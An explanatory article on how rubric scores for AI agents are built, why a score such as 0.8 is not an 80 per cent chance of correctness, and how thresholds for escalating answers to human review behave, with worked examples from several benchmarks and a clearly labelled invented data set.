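# Rubric Scores, the Probability of Being Correct, and Thresholds for Escalation

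## What is a rubric score, and how does it come to decide which answers get checked?

A rubric is a written list of criteria for grading a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to mark essays, and AI developers now use them to grade AI agents, which are programs built around a large language model that carry out a task over many steps, such as searching the web and writing a report on what they find. The grading produces a number called the rubric score. On a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, developers use the score to compare agents. In daily use, whoever runs the agent can also use the score to choose which answers to check. They accept the answers that score well and send the others to a person or a stronger model.

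Some tasks don't need a rubric because their answers can be checked directly, as with a sum or a program that has tests. A market report or a legal summary has no such test, and readers care about more than its facts. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out physics research and write a paper on it, uses automatic checks to establish whether the output is correct and a rubric to assess wider matters, such as how well the agent conducted and explained the research. An answer can therefore earn much of its rubric score for things other than being correct.

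A rubric score depends on criteria, weights, a judge and a formula. A criterion is a single requirement, such as "the report gives the monthly fee of both plans", and its weight is a number for how much it counts. The judge is the person or model that assesses how far an answer meets each criterion. Each assessment is called a verdict, and the formula adds up the verdicts. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for this kind of grading, allows criteria to be yes/no questions, ordered levels or unordered categories. Most rubrics for agents use yes/no questions or ordered levels.

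### A weighted checklist

In a checklist each criterion gets a yes or a no, and the score is the share of the total weight that the answer has earned. With $w_i$ for the weight of criterion $i$, and $v_i$ equal to 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i v_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose an agent has to compare two subscription plans for a customer with a fixed budget. Its rubric has three criteria: the report gives both monthly fees (weight 0.5), recommends the plan that fits the budget (0.3), and cites the official pricing page (0.2). A report that meets the first two criteria but omits the source scores 0.8. A report that gives the right fees and cites the right source but recommends the wrong plan scores 0.7.

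A full-size example is *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 203 research tasks from work and everyday life. Experts wrote 4,014 criteria, about 20 per task, and gave each a weight between 0 and 1 according to its importance for the user's request. The judge, Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro, receives the question, the agent's report and one criterion, and returns "true" or "false" with a reason of at most 30 words. It isn't given the weights, which are applied only when the verdicts are added up.

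One of the reports compared two ways of building an application on Dify, a platform for AI software. The report met 14 of its 18 criteria, or 78 per cent, but scored only 60.38 per cent because the four it missed carried nearly 40 per cent of the weight. One of those four required the report to state that a workflow can start in either of two ways and that the two are mutually exclusive. The report listed both ways but didn't say they were mutually exclusive, so the judge marked the criterion as failed and gave no partial credit.

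The LifeSearch experts wrote the facts to be checked into the criteria, so the judge does not need to look anything up. This makes verdicts quicker and more uniform, but it also means that the judge checks only what somebody thought to write down. *MyPCBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, explicitly instructs its judge to assess only the given item and ignore every other implicit requirement. Such narrow instructions are useful because a judge that weighs everything at once tends to let its impression of one quality affect its verdict on another. However, an error that no criterion mentions does not lower the answer's score.

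Designers vary the basic sum. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third verdict, "partially satisfied", worth half the weight, and criteria with negative weights for faults such as false statements or padding. *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (2026) gives a worked example of such a penalty. Two criteria with weights 10 and 5 receive 4 and 2 points out of 4, which makes 50 weighted points out of a possible 60. A fault with weight −10 receives 3 points, which subtracts 30. The final score is 20 out of 60, or 33.3 on a scale of 100.

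Sometimes the judge can't assess a criterion, perhaps because the answer refers to a file the judge can't open. Autorubric lets the user choose between skipping such a criterion and counting it as zero, among other options. *DuMateBench* (2026), which grades the files that office agents produce, always counts it as zero, so that missing evidence can never raise a score. Suppose the report on subscription plans does name a source this time, but the judge can't tell whether the page is the official one. If the formula skips that criterion, the report scores 0.8 out of a possible 0.8, or 1.0. If the formula counts it as zero, the report scores 0.8. With a cut-off at 0.9, someone checks the report only in the second case.

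### Levels on several dimensions

The second form has fewer criteria and finer verdicts. The judge places the answer on an ordered scale for each of several broad qualities, with a written description of each level. Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026), in *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, used this form on 70 management-consulting tasks. Their judges were people, former consultants at large firms, with one expert grading each answer and a second reviewing the grades. The five criteria were the same for every task:

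- data integrity: are the facts, figures and citations accurate?
- analytical rigour: is the reasoning sound and deep enough?
- relevance and focus: does the answer address the question asked?
- execution precision: did the agent carry out the calculations and other operations correctly?
- format and deliverability: could a client use the document as it stands?

Each criterion is scored as a whole number from 0 (absent or seriously flawed) to 3 (excellent). For execution precision, computational errors below 5 per cent still allow a 2, while results off by 10 per cent or more get a 1. For data integrity, fabricated data gets a 0. The rubric score is the mean of the five criterion scores, and dividing it by 3 puts it on the same 0-to-1 scale as a checklist.

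A rubric can also combine the two forms. DuMateBench gives each criterion a weight, as in a checklist, and has the judge score it from 0 to 4 using a description of each level.

### From a score to a gate

To turn a score into a decision, someone picks a threshold. An answer that scores at or above the threshold is accepted, which means it is used without further checking. An answer that scores below it is escalated to a person or a stronger model, who checks it before it is used. Raising the threshold sends more answers to reviewers and lets fewer through unchecked.

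The simplest strict gate requires an answer to meet every criterion. Both MyPCBench and *FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark for agents that look up financial information, report a second mark for this alongside the weighted score. For a checklist without penalties, requiring every criterion is the same as setting a threshold of 1.0. Most gates use a lower threshold, and the weighted score doesn't show which criteria a passing answer missed. As Sharma and colleagues point out, a score of 60 per cent can come from dangerous gaps in the core requirements or from a solid answer that lacks polish.

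Asthana and colleagues guard against this with a compound rule. Beside the rubric, each task has a set of yes/no checks on specific results, about 15 on average. An answer is acceptable only if all of the following hold:

- no criterion stands at 0
- the mean of the five levels is at least 2.5
- the answer passes at least 80 per cent of the yes/no checks

Five whole-number scores can't average exactly 2.5, so an answer needs at least 13 of the 15 available points to meet this rule, a mean of 2.6. An answer with a 0 on one criterion can reach at most 12 points, so the ban on zeros never rejects an answer that the required mean would have let through. An answer with a single 1 can still be accepted if its other scores are all 3, and that 1 may stand for results that are off by 10 per cent. Only the separate checks could catch such an error.

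Three research agents, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each attempted all 70 tasks. The rule accepted 15.7 per cent of the answers from OpenAI's agent and 12.9 per cent from each of the other two, or 29 of the 210 answers in total. Asthana and colleagues applied the rule to a benchmark, where nothing further happens to a rejected answer. A consulting firm that used the rule to screen answers would have had to escalate the other 181.

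A gate can also be applied to a whole AI system to decide whether it is ready for release. Komarla and Szymanski (2026) describe one in *MERCI Cards* and have tried it on criminal justice tools. The system's average score over many outputs must clear an overall threshold, and its average on each dimension must clear a separate floor, because a system can fail on one dimension and still have a high enough overall average. The release gate is applied once per version of the system, and a system that passes it can still produce an answer that should fail the gate on single answers, which is applied every time the agent answers.

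Komarla and Szymanski leave the weights and the threshold to the team that deploys the system, and ask only that the team write them down with its reasons. That is honest, but it doesn't explain how the team should know that 0.8 is a better choice than 0.7. The way a rubric score is made doesn't explain this either, because neither the weights nor the threshold is based on an error rate. The weights express what the people who wrote the rubric consider important, and the threshold expresses how much of it somebody wants to see.

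### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

A rubric score measures how fully an answer meets a list of requirements. Two other numbers, both called "confidence", often appear with it.

A judge's confidence is its estimate of how likely its verdict is to be right, whether the verdict is that a criterion is met or that a 2 is the right level. One can ask the model for this figure, or repeat the grading and see how often the verdicts agree. Komarla and Szymanski run their judge several times on each output and report the spread beside the score, and Autorubric tracks the agreement between different judges. Agreement shows that a verdict is stable, but not that it is right. Before settling on a judge, Wang and colleagues ran 11 judge configurations three times each on 402 criteria for which human experts had already agreed the verdicts. The most stable one, Gemini 3.5 Flash with its reasoning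 switched off, gave the same verdict in all three runs on 99.0 per cent of the criteria but matched the experts only 75.62 per cent of the time. Even a judge that is both stable and right will give a score of 0.6 to an answer that plainly meets 60 per cent of the weighted criteria, because reliability doesn't raise the score.

The other is the agent's confidence in its own answer, which it may state as a percentage or convey by tone. This confidence may have little to do with quality, as one of the consulting tasks shows. The agent had to advise a clothing company whether to ship 4,500 containers under a fixed contract for $9.9 million or at market rates plus a fuel surcharge. A policy file contained a placeholder fuel price of $400 a ton, which the agent was supposed to replace with the live price. With the placeholder, the market option costs $8.19 million and looks like the obvious choice.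 At a live price of $620, it costs $9.97 million, and the fixed contract is cheaper. Several agents used the placeholder and produced what Asthana and colleagues call a "confident but wrong recommendation". A judge could still be entirely certain, and correct, that such a memo deserves a 3 for its format.

None of these numbers is, as it stands, the probability that the answer is correct. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) score code by the weighted share of criteria it meets, and they warn against reading a score of 0.8 as a probability of passing tests. Only a comparison with known outcomes can show whether a number matches the real share of correct answers (its calibration), or at least ranks correct answers above wrong ones (its discrimination).

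### A thousand invented answers

Such a comparison needs labels, which are trusted records of whether each answer was a failure, meaning that it was wrong by some test independent of the rubric. For example, someone could redo a calculation from the original data, or an expert could check a recommendation against the facts. The experts' verdicts in LifeSearch record whether a report met a criterion. They are not labels in this sense, because a report can meet its criteria and still mislead the customer.

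The following data set is invented, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. Later examples use the same figures. An agent gave 1,000 answers to one kind of task. One judge scored them all with the same kind of rubric, and every answer has a label. Each score band includes its lower limit, so a score of exactly 0.8 belongs to the band from 0.8 to 0.9. The top band also includes 1.0. No answer scored below 0.5.

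| Rubric score | Answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 20 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 250 | 50 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 150 | 75 |
| 0.5–0.7 | 100 | 85 |
| All | 1,000 | 230 |

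## Why is a score of 0.8 not an 80 per cent chance of being correct?

In the invented data, 200 of the 250 answers that scored between 0.8 and 0.9 were correct, which is exactly 80 per cent. The score resembles a probability in this band only by coincidence. Only half of the answers that scored between 0.7 and 0.8 were correct, and only 15 per cent of those that scored between 0.5 and 0.7 were.

### Calibration and discrimination

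A score is calibrated if, for every value $s$ that it takes,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

For scores to be probabilities of being correct, 80 per cent of answers with a score of 0.8 must be correct, 60 per cent of those with a score of 0.6, and so on. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the probability describes a group of answers in a particular workload, such as one agent's answers to one kind of task.

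A thousand answers are too few to check the equation at every value, so analysts sort the answers into bands and compare each band's average score with its share of correct answers. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each band. If we use the midpoint of each band as its average score, the gaps in the invented data are 1, 5, 25 and 45 percentage points, and the expected calibration error is 0.10. The error is this small only because half of the answers lie in the top band, where the gap is one point.

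Calibration also implies that the average score equals the overall share of correct answers. The invented scores fail this test too, because only 77 per cent of the answers are correct, but the average score would be 0.805 even if every answer had the lowest score in its band.

Discrimination is a different property. It concerns only whether correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, and the usual measure of it is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The invented data contain 770 correct and 230 wrong answers, which make 177,100 pairs. The correct answer is in the higher band in 139,175 of them, and both answers are in the same band in another 26,500. The AUROC is therefore

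$$\frac{139{,}175 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 26{,}500}{177{,}100} \approx 0.86$$

A value of 1 would mean that every correct answer outscored every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

A score can be calibrated without distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones, and vice versa. A judge that gave all thousand answers a score of 0.77 would be perfectly calibrated on this workload, but its scores would be useless for deciding which answers to check.

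### What the number measures

Gerek and colleagues define their score for code changes as an estimate of the weighted share of a full set of requirements that a change satisfies. The full set contains every requirement that a maintainer who knows the code would set for the task and that a reader could check without running anything. The score differs from that share because the rubric contains only a sample of the requirements and the judge gets some verdicts wrong.

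Even if neither error occurred, a score of 0.8 would mean that the change satisfies 80 per cent of the weighted requirements, which is a fact about one piece of code rather than a probability. The target does not cover faults that appear only when the program runs, and Gerek and colleagues warn that a high score gives no assurance against them.

Agents often meet many requirements without meeting all of them. Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, gave seven models 100 programming tasks, with five attempts at each, and graded the results mostly with automatic checks. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3 per cent on average, but only 26.6 per cent of its attempts earned full credit. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 40.0 per cent and earned full credit on 3.8 per cent. If "correct" means meeting every criterion and the scores were calibrated, each model's average score would equal its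 percentage of attempts with full credit. Full credit is the rubric's own standard and not an independent label, but an outside test would have to be very lenient to close gaps this large.

The consulting benchmark had a similar result. Asthana and colleagues combine the rubric and the yes/no checks into a score out of 100, which drops to zero if any criterion is scored 0. Google's agent averaged 52.6 and Anthropic's 38.5, yet the same share of answers from each met the acceptance rule.

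Partial credit helps such benchmarks distinguish between models. Under pass/fail grading, the four weakest models in ExpertCrowd-SWE would all have scored between 1 and 4 per cent. With partial credit, they range from 32.2 to 40.0 per cent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash is clearly ahead of the other three. A score can therefore be useful for comparing models even if it is a poor guide to whether an answer can be used unchecked.

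In his chapter *Validity* (1989), written for the field of educational testing, the psychologist Samuel Messick treated validity as a judgement about how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on a score. On this view, a rubric's validity has to be judged separately for each use. Evidence that it ranks agents well supports using it to rank agents, but using it to set a threshold for escalation requires separate evidence.

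### Good marks can make up for a wrong answer

Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight, and one of them requires the correct key figure. An answer that gets only the figure wrong scores 0.9. An answer that has the right figure but fails two formatting criteria scores 0.8. A threshold of 0.85 accepts the wrong answer and escalates the right one.

*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a paper on setting weights, gives a small example in which, with equal weights, a wrong answer about the capital of France scores higher than the right one because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. The paper also notes that overlapping criteria can reward the same quality more than once.

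Giving important criteria more weight helps, but the weight has to be large. If a criterion has a share $w$ of the total weight, an output that fails it can score at most $1 - w$. With a threshold of $t$, the failure is certain to trigger escalation only if $w > 1 - t$. At a threshold of 0.8, the criterion needs more than a fifth of the weight, and a criterion in a long rubric rarely has that much. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build financial spreadsheets, the rubric has up to 129 criteria. When all of them apply, the heaviest criterion is the accuracy of the final calculation, with 10.36 per cent of the weight. A spreadsheet that fails only this criterion scores about 0.90, which is above the threshold.

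The weights may also be wrong. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, studied 60 expert-written rubrics for two agent benchmarks. For each task, a panel voted on whether each criterion was essential. The researchers compared the order of the weights with the order of the votes for 48 rubrics; they couldn't do this for the other 12 because the panel had rated every criterion the same. In 10 of the 48, the correlation was negative, meaning that the rubric tended to give more weight to criteria the panel thought less essential. The average correlation was positive but weak, at 0.195.

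The panel, however, was one language model, GPT-5.5, playing five expert roles. Where it disagreed with the experts who wrote a rubric, the experts may have been right. Five votes also give only a coarse ranking, so some of the slightly negative correlations could be due to chance. The result is a reason to check weights against independent judgement, but it doesn't establish that a fifth of expert rubrics tend to give more weight to less important criteria.

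Another measure depends less on the exact order. They took the criteria that most of the panel called essential and calculated the score of an answer that fails the lightest of these and meets every other criterion. Across the expert rubrics, this score averaged 0.95. Essential criteria carried 83.5 per cent of the weight on average, but it was spread so thinly that failing one of them could lower the score very little.

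Bad weighting is one of nine faults in the classification that Aich and colleagues built from expert critiques of 85 rubrics:

| Fault | What is wrong with the rubric |
|---|---|
| Subjective language | Words such as "clear" have no agreed standard |
| Ungrounded verification | The judge must check facts but has no reference or procedure |
| Non-atomic criteria | One criterion bundles several requirements |
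| Missing criteria | No criterion covers something the task requires |
| Rigidity | A criterion demands more than the task does |
| Redundancy | Several criteria reward the same thing |
| Hackability | Padding or other surface features can earn top marks |
| Misalignment | A criterion grades the wrong objective |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor criteria can make up for failing the main requirement |

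Several flaws in a rubric, including bad weighting, can raise the score of a wrong answer even when the judge applies every criterion perfectly. In one example of bad weighting, a memo must recommend whether to keep a freeze in place. The correct filename, one correct statistic and clear headings earn 5 points each, and the right recommendation earns 1. A memo with the wrong recommendation can therefore score 15 out of 16, or 0.94.

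To test whether such faults can be detected before a rubric is used, the team planted them in sound rubrics and computed 17 measures of quality. A simple classifier that used the changes in these measures identified which of eight kinds of fault had been planted in 75.0 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 56.7 per cent of cases after reading the task and the rubric, but the classifier in effect had the undamaged version for comparison and Claude did not. When the team shifted weight from essential to minor criteria without changing the wording, 16 of the 17 measures did not change, so a review of the wording can miss this fault.

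### Must-pass criteria

Many designers respond by letting certain criteria override the sum. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), which uses rubrics to train models, criticises weighted sums for treating all gains as "mutually compensatory". Its formula sets the content score to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. In one task from *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), an agent programs a milling machine and gets zero if the tool would collide with something or gouge the part, however closely the simulated part matches the design.

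*InvisibleBench* (Madad, 2025) applies the idea to the release of AI companions for people who care for a relative. To pass, a system needs a score of at least 70 per cent and no "autofail", such as giving medical advice or missing an explicit suicidal statement. The highest-scoring of four models reached 75.9 per cent, which meets the first condition, but none of the four detected more than 44.8 per cent of crises.

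In *KWBench*, Maloo (2026) gives the fullest argument for such rules. His benchmark has 223 professional tasks, each with five mandatory criteria and ten others, and an answer that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. He argues that expertise is "conjunctive", so a contract review that misses the liability clause does harm however well it covers the rest. In one task, the agent writes an improvement plan for a difficult engineer who once sued a former employer. If even one goal depends on feedback from colleagues, the engineer could claim in court that they were biased, so the plan fails even if it has four good goals. Across the benchmark, answers that scored zero still met roughly half of the non-mandatory criteria. A plain weighted sum would have given them credit for polished work on the wrong problem.

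A must-pass rule stops high marks on other criteria from making up for the faults it covers. In ExpertCrowd-SWE, such rules lowered the score of about one attempt in ten, and without them Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 3.7 points more. If failing a must-pass criterion only caps the score, the cap must be below the escalation threshold to prevent the answer from being accepted. One kind of must-pass criterion in ExpertCrowd-SWE caps the score at, for example, 0.60, and an answer with that score would still pass a threshold of 0.5.

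Maloo derives his mandatory criteria from predicted mistakes, so an answer can pass them all and still be wrong in a way that nobody predicted. The chance of a judging error also grows with the number of criteria. If a judge gets each of five mandatory verdicts wrong 5 per cent of the time, independently, an answer that meets all five criteria has only a $0.95^5 \approx 77$ per cent chance of passing.

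Strict gates also discard information. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, uses a gate for the core conclusion in some kinds of task but not in tasks with many separate constraints, because with a gate, missing one constraint would count the same as missing twenty.

Even for answers that pass, the score is not a probability of being correct. KWBench gives these answers 0.40 for passing and up to 0.60 more for depth and excellence. An answer at 0.45 and an answer at 0.95 have both met every mandatory criterion, and only correctness labels could show how often answers at either score are right.

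### Nothing fixes the scale

KWBench and ExpertCrowd-SWE both report scores between 0 and 1, but the same score can mean different things. An answer that scores 0.6 in KWBench has met all the mandatory criteria, whereas an attempt that scores 0.6 in ExpertCrowd-SWE may have failed one and had its score capped. The meaning of a score can also vary between tasks in the same benchmark. Gerek and colleagues, whose method generates a new rubric for each task, consider raw scores comparable only under the same rubric.

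The problem remains even when the rubric and the judge stay the same. Squaring every score in the set of a thousand invented answers turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.8 into 0.64, but it keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.86. A threshold of 0.64 now accepts exactly the answers that a threshold of 0.8 accepted before. But someone who reads scores as probabilities would now think an answer that used to score 0.8 has a 64 per cent chance of being correct, instead of 80 per cent.

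The original scores are not necessarily better probabilities than their squares. If every answer sits at the middle of its band, squaring reduces the expected calibration error from 0.10 to 0.08, so the squared scores are slightly better probabilities, even though nobody chose squaring for that purpose. Labelled outcomes are needed to tell which version is closer to the true probabilities. With enough of them, one can fit a calibration map, a function that converts scores into probabilities.

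In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by the changes one can make to the numbers without losing what they express. On an ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, the numbers express only an order, so any change that keeps the order is allowed. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences mean equal amounts. A checklist score has a fixed meaning as the share of weighted requirements met, but as a sign of correctness it is at best ordinal until someone compares it with outcomes.

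In rubrics with levels, this problem arises earlier, when the formula averages the levels. The consulting rubric treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 2 to 3. Suppose one answer gets a 2 on all five criteria and another gets three 3s and two 1s. Their averages are 2.0 and 2.2, so the uneven answer ranks higher. But if a 2 is almost as good as a 3 and should count as 2.5, the averages become 2.5 and 2.2, and the even answer ranks higher. Squaring the final score would not change the order. Stevens thought that, strictly speaking, one shouldn't average ordinal numbers, but he accepted that doing so often gives useful results. Labels can again be used to test whether it does for a given rubric.

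### The same score from a weaker agent

Even if each score perfectly matches the observed share of correct answers, the match can fail when the agent is right less often. Under Bayes' rule, the probability that an answer is correct depends on both its score and how often the agent is right overall.

Of the 770 correct answers in the invented data, 680 scored at least 0.8, or 88.3 per cent. Of the 230 wrong answers, 70 did, or 30.4 per cent. Let $\pi$ be the share of all answers that are correct. Then

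$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} \ge 0.8) = \frac{0.883\,\pi}{0.883\,\pi + 0.304\,(1-\pi)}$$

With $\pi = 0.77$, as in the data, the result is 90.7 per cent, the same as counting 680 correct answers among the 750 with such scores. Now suppose that the agent faces harder tasks and only half of its answers are correct. The rubric and the judge stay the same, and so do the percentages of correct and wrong answers that reach 0.8. With $\pi = 0.5$, the result is 74.4 per cent. The same calculation for each band gives:

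| Rubric score | Correct if 77% of all answers are correct | Correct if 50% of all answers are correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.9–1.0 | 96.0% | 87.8% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 80.0% | 54.4% |
| 0.7–0.8 | 50.0% | 23.0% |
| 0.5–0.7 | 15.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.8 or more | 90.7% | 74.4% |

Just over half of the answers in the 0.8 to 0.9 band are now correct, although the band looked well calibrated at first. Of the answers accepted at a threshold of 0.8, 25.6 per cent are now wrong, up from 9.3 per cent. The AUROC doesn't change, because it measures how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of how many there are of each. A team that monitored only the AUROC would therefore miss the change.

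A correct answer is 2.9 times as likely as a wrong one to score at least 0.8 (88.3 divided by 30.4). A score in that range therefore multiplies the odds of being correct by 2.9. The starting odds depend on the agent and its tasks. If 77 per cent of answers are correct, the odds start at 3.35 to 1 and rise to 9.7 to 1. If half are correct, they start at 1 to 1 and rise to 2.9 to 1.

Starting odds differ greatly in practice. On the same 100 programming tasks with the same graders, the share of attempts that earned full credit ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 1.0 per cent for Grok 4.6. If the invented multiplier of 2.9 applied to agents with those success rates, a score of at least 0.8 would mean a 51 per cent chance of success for the stronger agent and a 3 per cent chance for the weaker one.

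The calculation assumes that wrong answers score the same way in both workloads, but they may not. A weaker agent might make cruder mistakes that the rubric catches more easily, which would raise the multiplier and make the drop smaller. Harder tasks might produce subtler mistakes, which would lower the multiplier and make the drop larger. In either case, we can't assume that a probability measured on one workload holds for another.

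### When the rubric contains correctness itself

Someone who reads the score as a probability could reply that these are faults of bad rubrics, and that a good rubric would include correctness, so its score should be close to a probability.

When one criterion requires the answer to be correct and the judge can verify this, the verdict on that criterion is excellent evidence, but the total score can hide it. In the rubric for subscription plans, the recommendation had a weight of 0.3 and the source 0.2, so a report that lacked only the source scored 0.8. If the two weights were swapped, a report that got only the recommendation wrong would score 0.8. It is better to use a reliable verdict on correctness directly and leave the total score out of the decision. However, rubrics are most common where no judge can give such a verdict.

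The reply is stronger if an answer is correct exactly when it meets every criterion. With a perfect judge, a score of 1.0 then means that the answer is certainly correct. But an answer that scores 0.8 has failed something essential, so its chance of being correct is zero. The gap between the score and the probability is therefore largest just below 1.0. If the judge makes mistakes, the drop from certainty to zero is less sharp, because the judge marks some correct answers down to 0.8.

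The setup in *RubricRefine* (LeVine, Evers and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this favourable case. Agents write short programs that call several software tools. Before each program runs, a model scores it from 1 to 10 using a rubric that checks whether the program picks the right tools, passes them the right data and returns a result of the right form. LeVine and colleagues divided the score by 10, treated it as a probability and compared it with whether the program produced exactly the right answer. On 240 programs with GPT-4.1 as the model, the expected calibration error was 0.115, and they describe the score as well calibrated in every band.

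This is evidence that a rubric score can behave roughly like a probability without any fitting, but it doesn't support the plain weighted sum. The scale has must-pass rules built in, because the judge is instructed to cap the score at 7 if any critical check fails and to reserve 10 for programs that pass all of them. The agreement also varied with the model. With Gemma 4 26B, a smaller model that anyone can download, the middle scores were poorly calibrated, although a top score still distinguished good programs.

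The criteria came from the tools' documentation, so their quality depended on it. When LeVine and colleagues put wrong parameter names into the documentation, their method lost its advantage over the alternatives and did worse. The errors made the rubric's definition of correctness wrong, so a program could meet the criteria and still fail when it ran.

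## What happens when rubric scores are checked against known outcomes?

Programming is a convenient field for this check because tests can show, without a rubric, whether an agent's code works. Gerek and colleagues compared rubric scores with test results for 7,291 patches from fifteen AI systems. A patch is a set of changes to an existing program's files, usually to fix a fault or add a feature. Gerek and colleagues designed their rubrics for projects without usable tests, but used tasks with tests to make this comparison possible.

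### How an agent writes a rubric for code

The method builds on agentic rubrics, which an AI agent writes after exploring the program that needs changing. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) introduced them as a way to choose among several patches for the same task. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, wrote 16 patches for each of 500 tasks. The patch with the highest rubric score passed the tests on 40.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 22.6 per cent for a patch picked at random.

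At least one of the 16 patches passed on 51.4 per cent of tasks, and the rubric picked a passing patch on about four out of five of those tasks. Nearly six in ten of the top-scoring patches still failed, mostly because none of the 16 was right. So a rubric can be good at picking the best answer from a group even if that answer is often wrong.

Gerek and colleagues use the score to measure each patch rather than to pick a winner. For each task, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 receives the task description and a copy of the program's files from before the change. The copy has no version history, so the agent can't look up the real solution. After reading the relevant code, the agent writes yes/no criteria with weights of 1 (nice to have), 2 (important) or 3 (must have). The criteria fall into four groups:

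- file change: does the patch edit the right places and nothing else?
- spec alignment: does it do what the task description asks?
- integrity: does it leave tests, dependencies and unrelated code alone?
- runtime: does the code imply the right behaviour when it runs?

The agent has instructions to write only criteria that any correct solution could meet, whatever its approach. It aims for about eight criteria, plus one for every 12 changed lines in the reference patch, the solution the program's developers adopted. The agent learns the length of the reference patch but never sees the patch itself. The median rubric had 10 criteria.

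The judge, GPT-5.4, receives the task description, the patch and the criteria, but not their weights or the rest of the program, and it can't run anything. It returns all its verdicts in one reply, and the usual checklist formula turns them into a score. Gerek and colleagues warn that a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the patch has an 80% chance of passing the tests or that 80% of the task is complete.

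### Passing patches usually score higher

The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from twelve open-source Python projects. A patch passes if it passes every test the benchmark sets for the task. The weakest of the fifteen systems passed on 25.2 per cent of the tasks it attempted, and the strongest on 79.2 per cent.

Gerek and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each of the 400 tasks that had both passing and failing patches. The average was 0.826. On 109 tasks, every passing patch outscored every failing one, but on 35 tasks the scores did no better than guessing.

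The instructions for the agent that writes the rubrics were tuned using 85 of the 500 tasks and their test results. On the remaining tasks, the average AUROC was slightly higher, at 0.838, so the tuning doesn't explain the good result.

The integrity criteria did little to separate correct patches from incorrect ones. On their own they had an AUROC of 0.583, while each of the other three groups of criteria had one between 0.76 and 0.78. A patch that doesn't change the tests or unrelated code earns the integrity marks whether or not it solves the problem.

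Across all tasks, passing patches scored much higher on average than failing ones:

| Patches | Number | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Passing | 3,685 | 0.836 | 0.885 |
| Failing | 3,606 | 0.513 | 0.500 |
| Reference | 500 | 0.814 | 0.880 |

The two groups still overlap. Of the failing patches, 645 (17.9 per cent) scored at least 0.836, the average for passing patches. Of the passing patches, 289 (7.8 per cent) scored no more than 0.513, the average for failing patches.

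These figures allow a rough estimate of how a gate would have performed. A threshold of 0.836 would have escalated 82.1 per cent of the failing patches and accepted the other 645. It would also have accepted at least half of the passing patches, whose median score is 0.885, and at most 3,396 of them, the number that scored above 0.513. Between 16 and 26 per cent of the accepted patches would have failed their tests, far below the 49 per cent if every patch had been accepted. But if the scores were calibrated, fewer than 15 per cent of the accepted patches would have failed, so scores in this range overstated the probability of passing.

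All 500 reference patches pass the tests, and the developers adopted them, yet only 59 met every rubric criterion. Another 47, or 9.4 per cent, scored below 0.5. A quarter scored below 0.739, so a threshold of 0.8 would have escalated at least a quarter of the developers' own solutions. The scores alone don't show whether a patch lost marks because a criterion was too strict, the patch had a real shortcoming or the judge made a mistake.

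### A new rubric changes the score

The judge was fairly consistent as long as the rubric stayed the same. Gerek and colleagues had it grade 400 patches five times each, and 275 received the same score every time. The standard deviation of a patch's five scores averaged 0.020.

The rubrics varied more. For 100 of the tasks, the agent wrote three rubrics independently, with the same model and instructions. A patch's score differed by about 0.11 on average between rubrics. A patch that scored 0.85 under one rubric could easily score 0.74 under another, so a threshold of 0.8 would accept it under the first and escalate it under the second.

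The average AUROC ranged only from 0.818 to 0.842 across the three sets of rubrics, so they were about equally good at ranking patches overall. But when the researchers compared the order of four patches per task, any two sets gave the same order on only about a third of the tasks.

The standard deviation of scores between rubrics was four times that between repeated gradings with the same rubric. A team that tests its judge only by grading repeatedly with one rubric and finds a spread of 0.02 could therefore wrongly conclude that a score of 0.85 is safely above a threshold of 0.8.

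### Stronger agents fail with higher scores

Passing patches had similar average scores across systems, between 0.766 and 0.884. The average for failing patches rose with the system's success rate, so the gap between a system's passing and failing patches shrank from 0.480 for the weakest system to 0.062 for the strongest.

One reason is that stronger systems' failing patches tend to come closer to passing. Patches that passed only some of the tests for the new behaviour, or passed all of them but broke something that worked before, made up 3.8 per cent of the weakest system's failures and 29.8 per cent of the strongest system's.

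This pattern is useful for comparing agents. Ranking the fifteen systems by the average score of their failing patches gives almost the same order as ranking them by success rate, with a rank correlation of 0.968 (1 would be an identical order). The scores therefore contain information about failing patches that a "fail" result alone does not.

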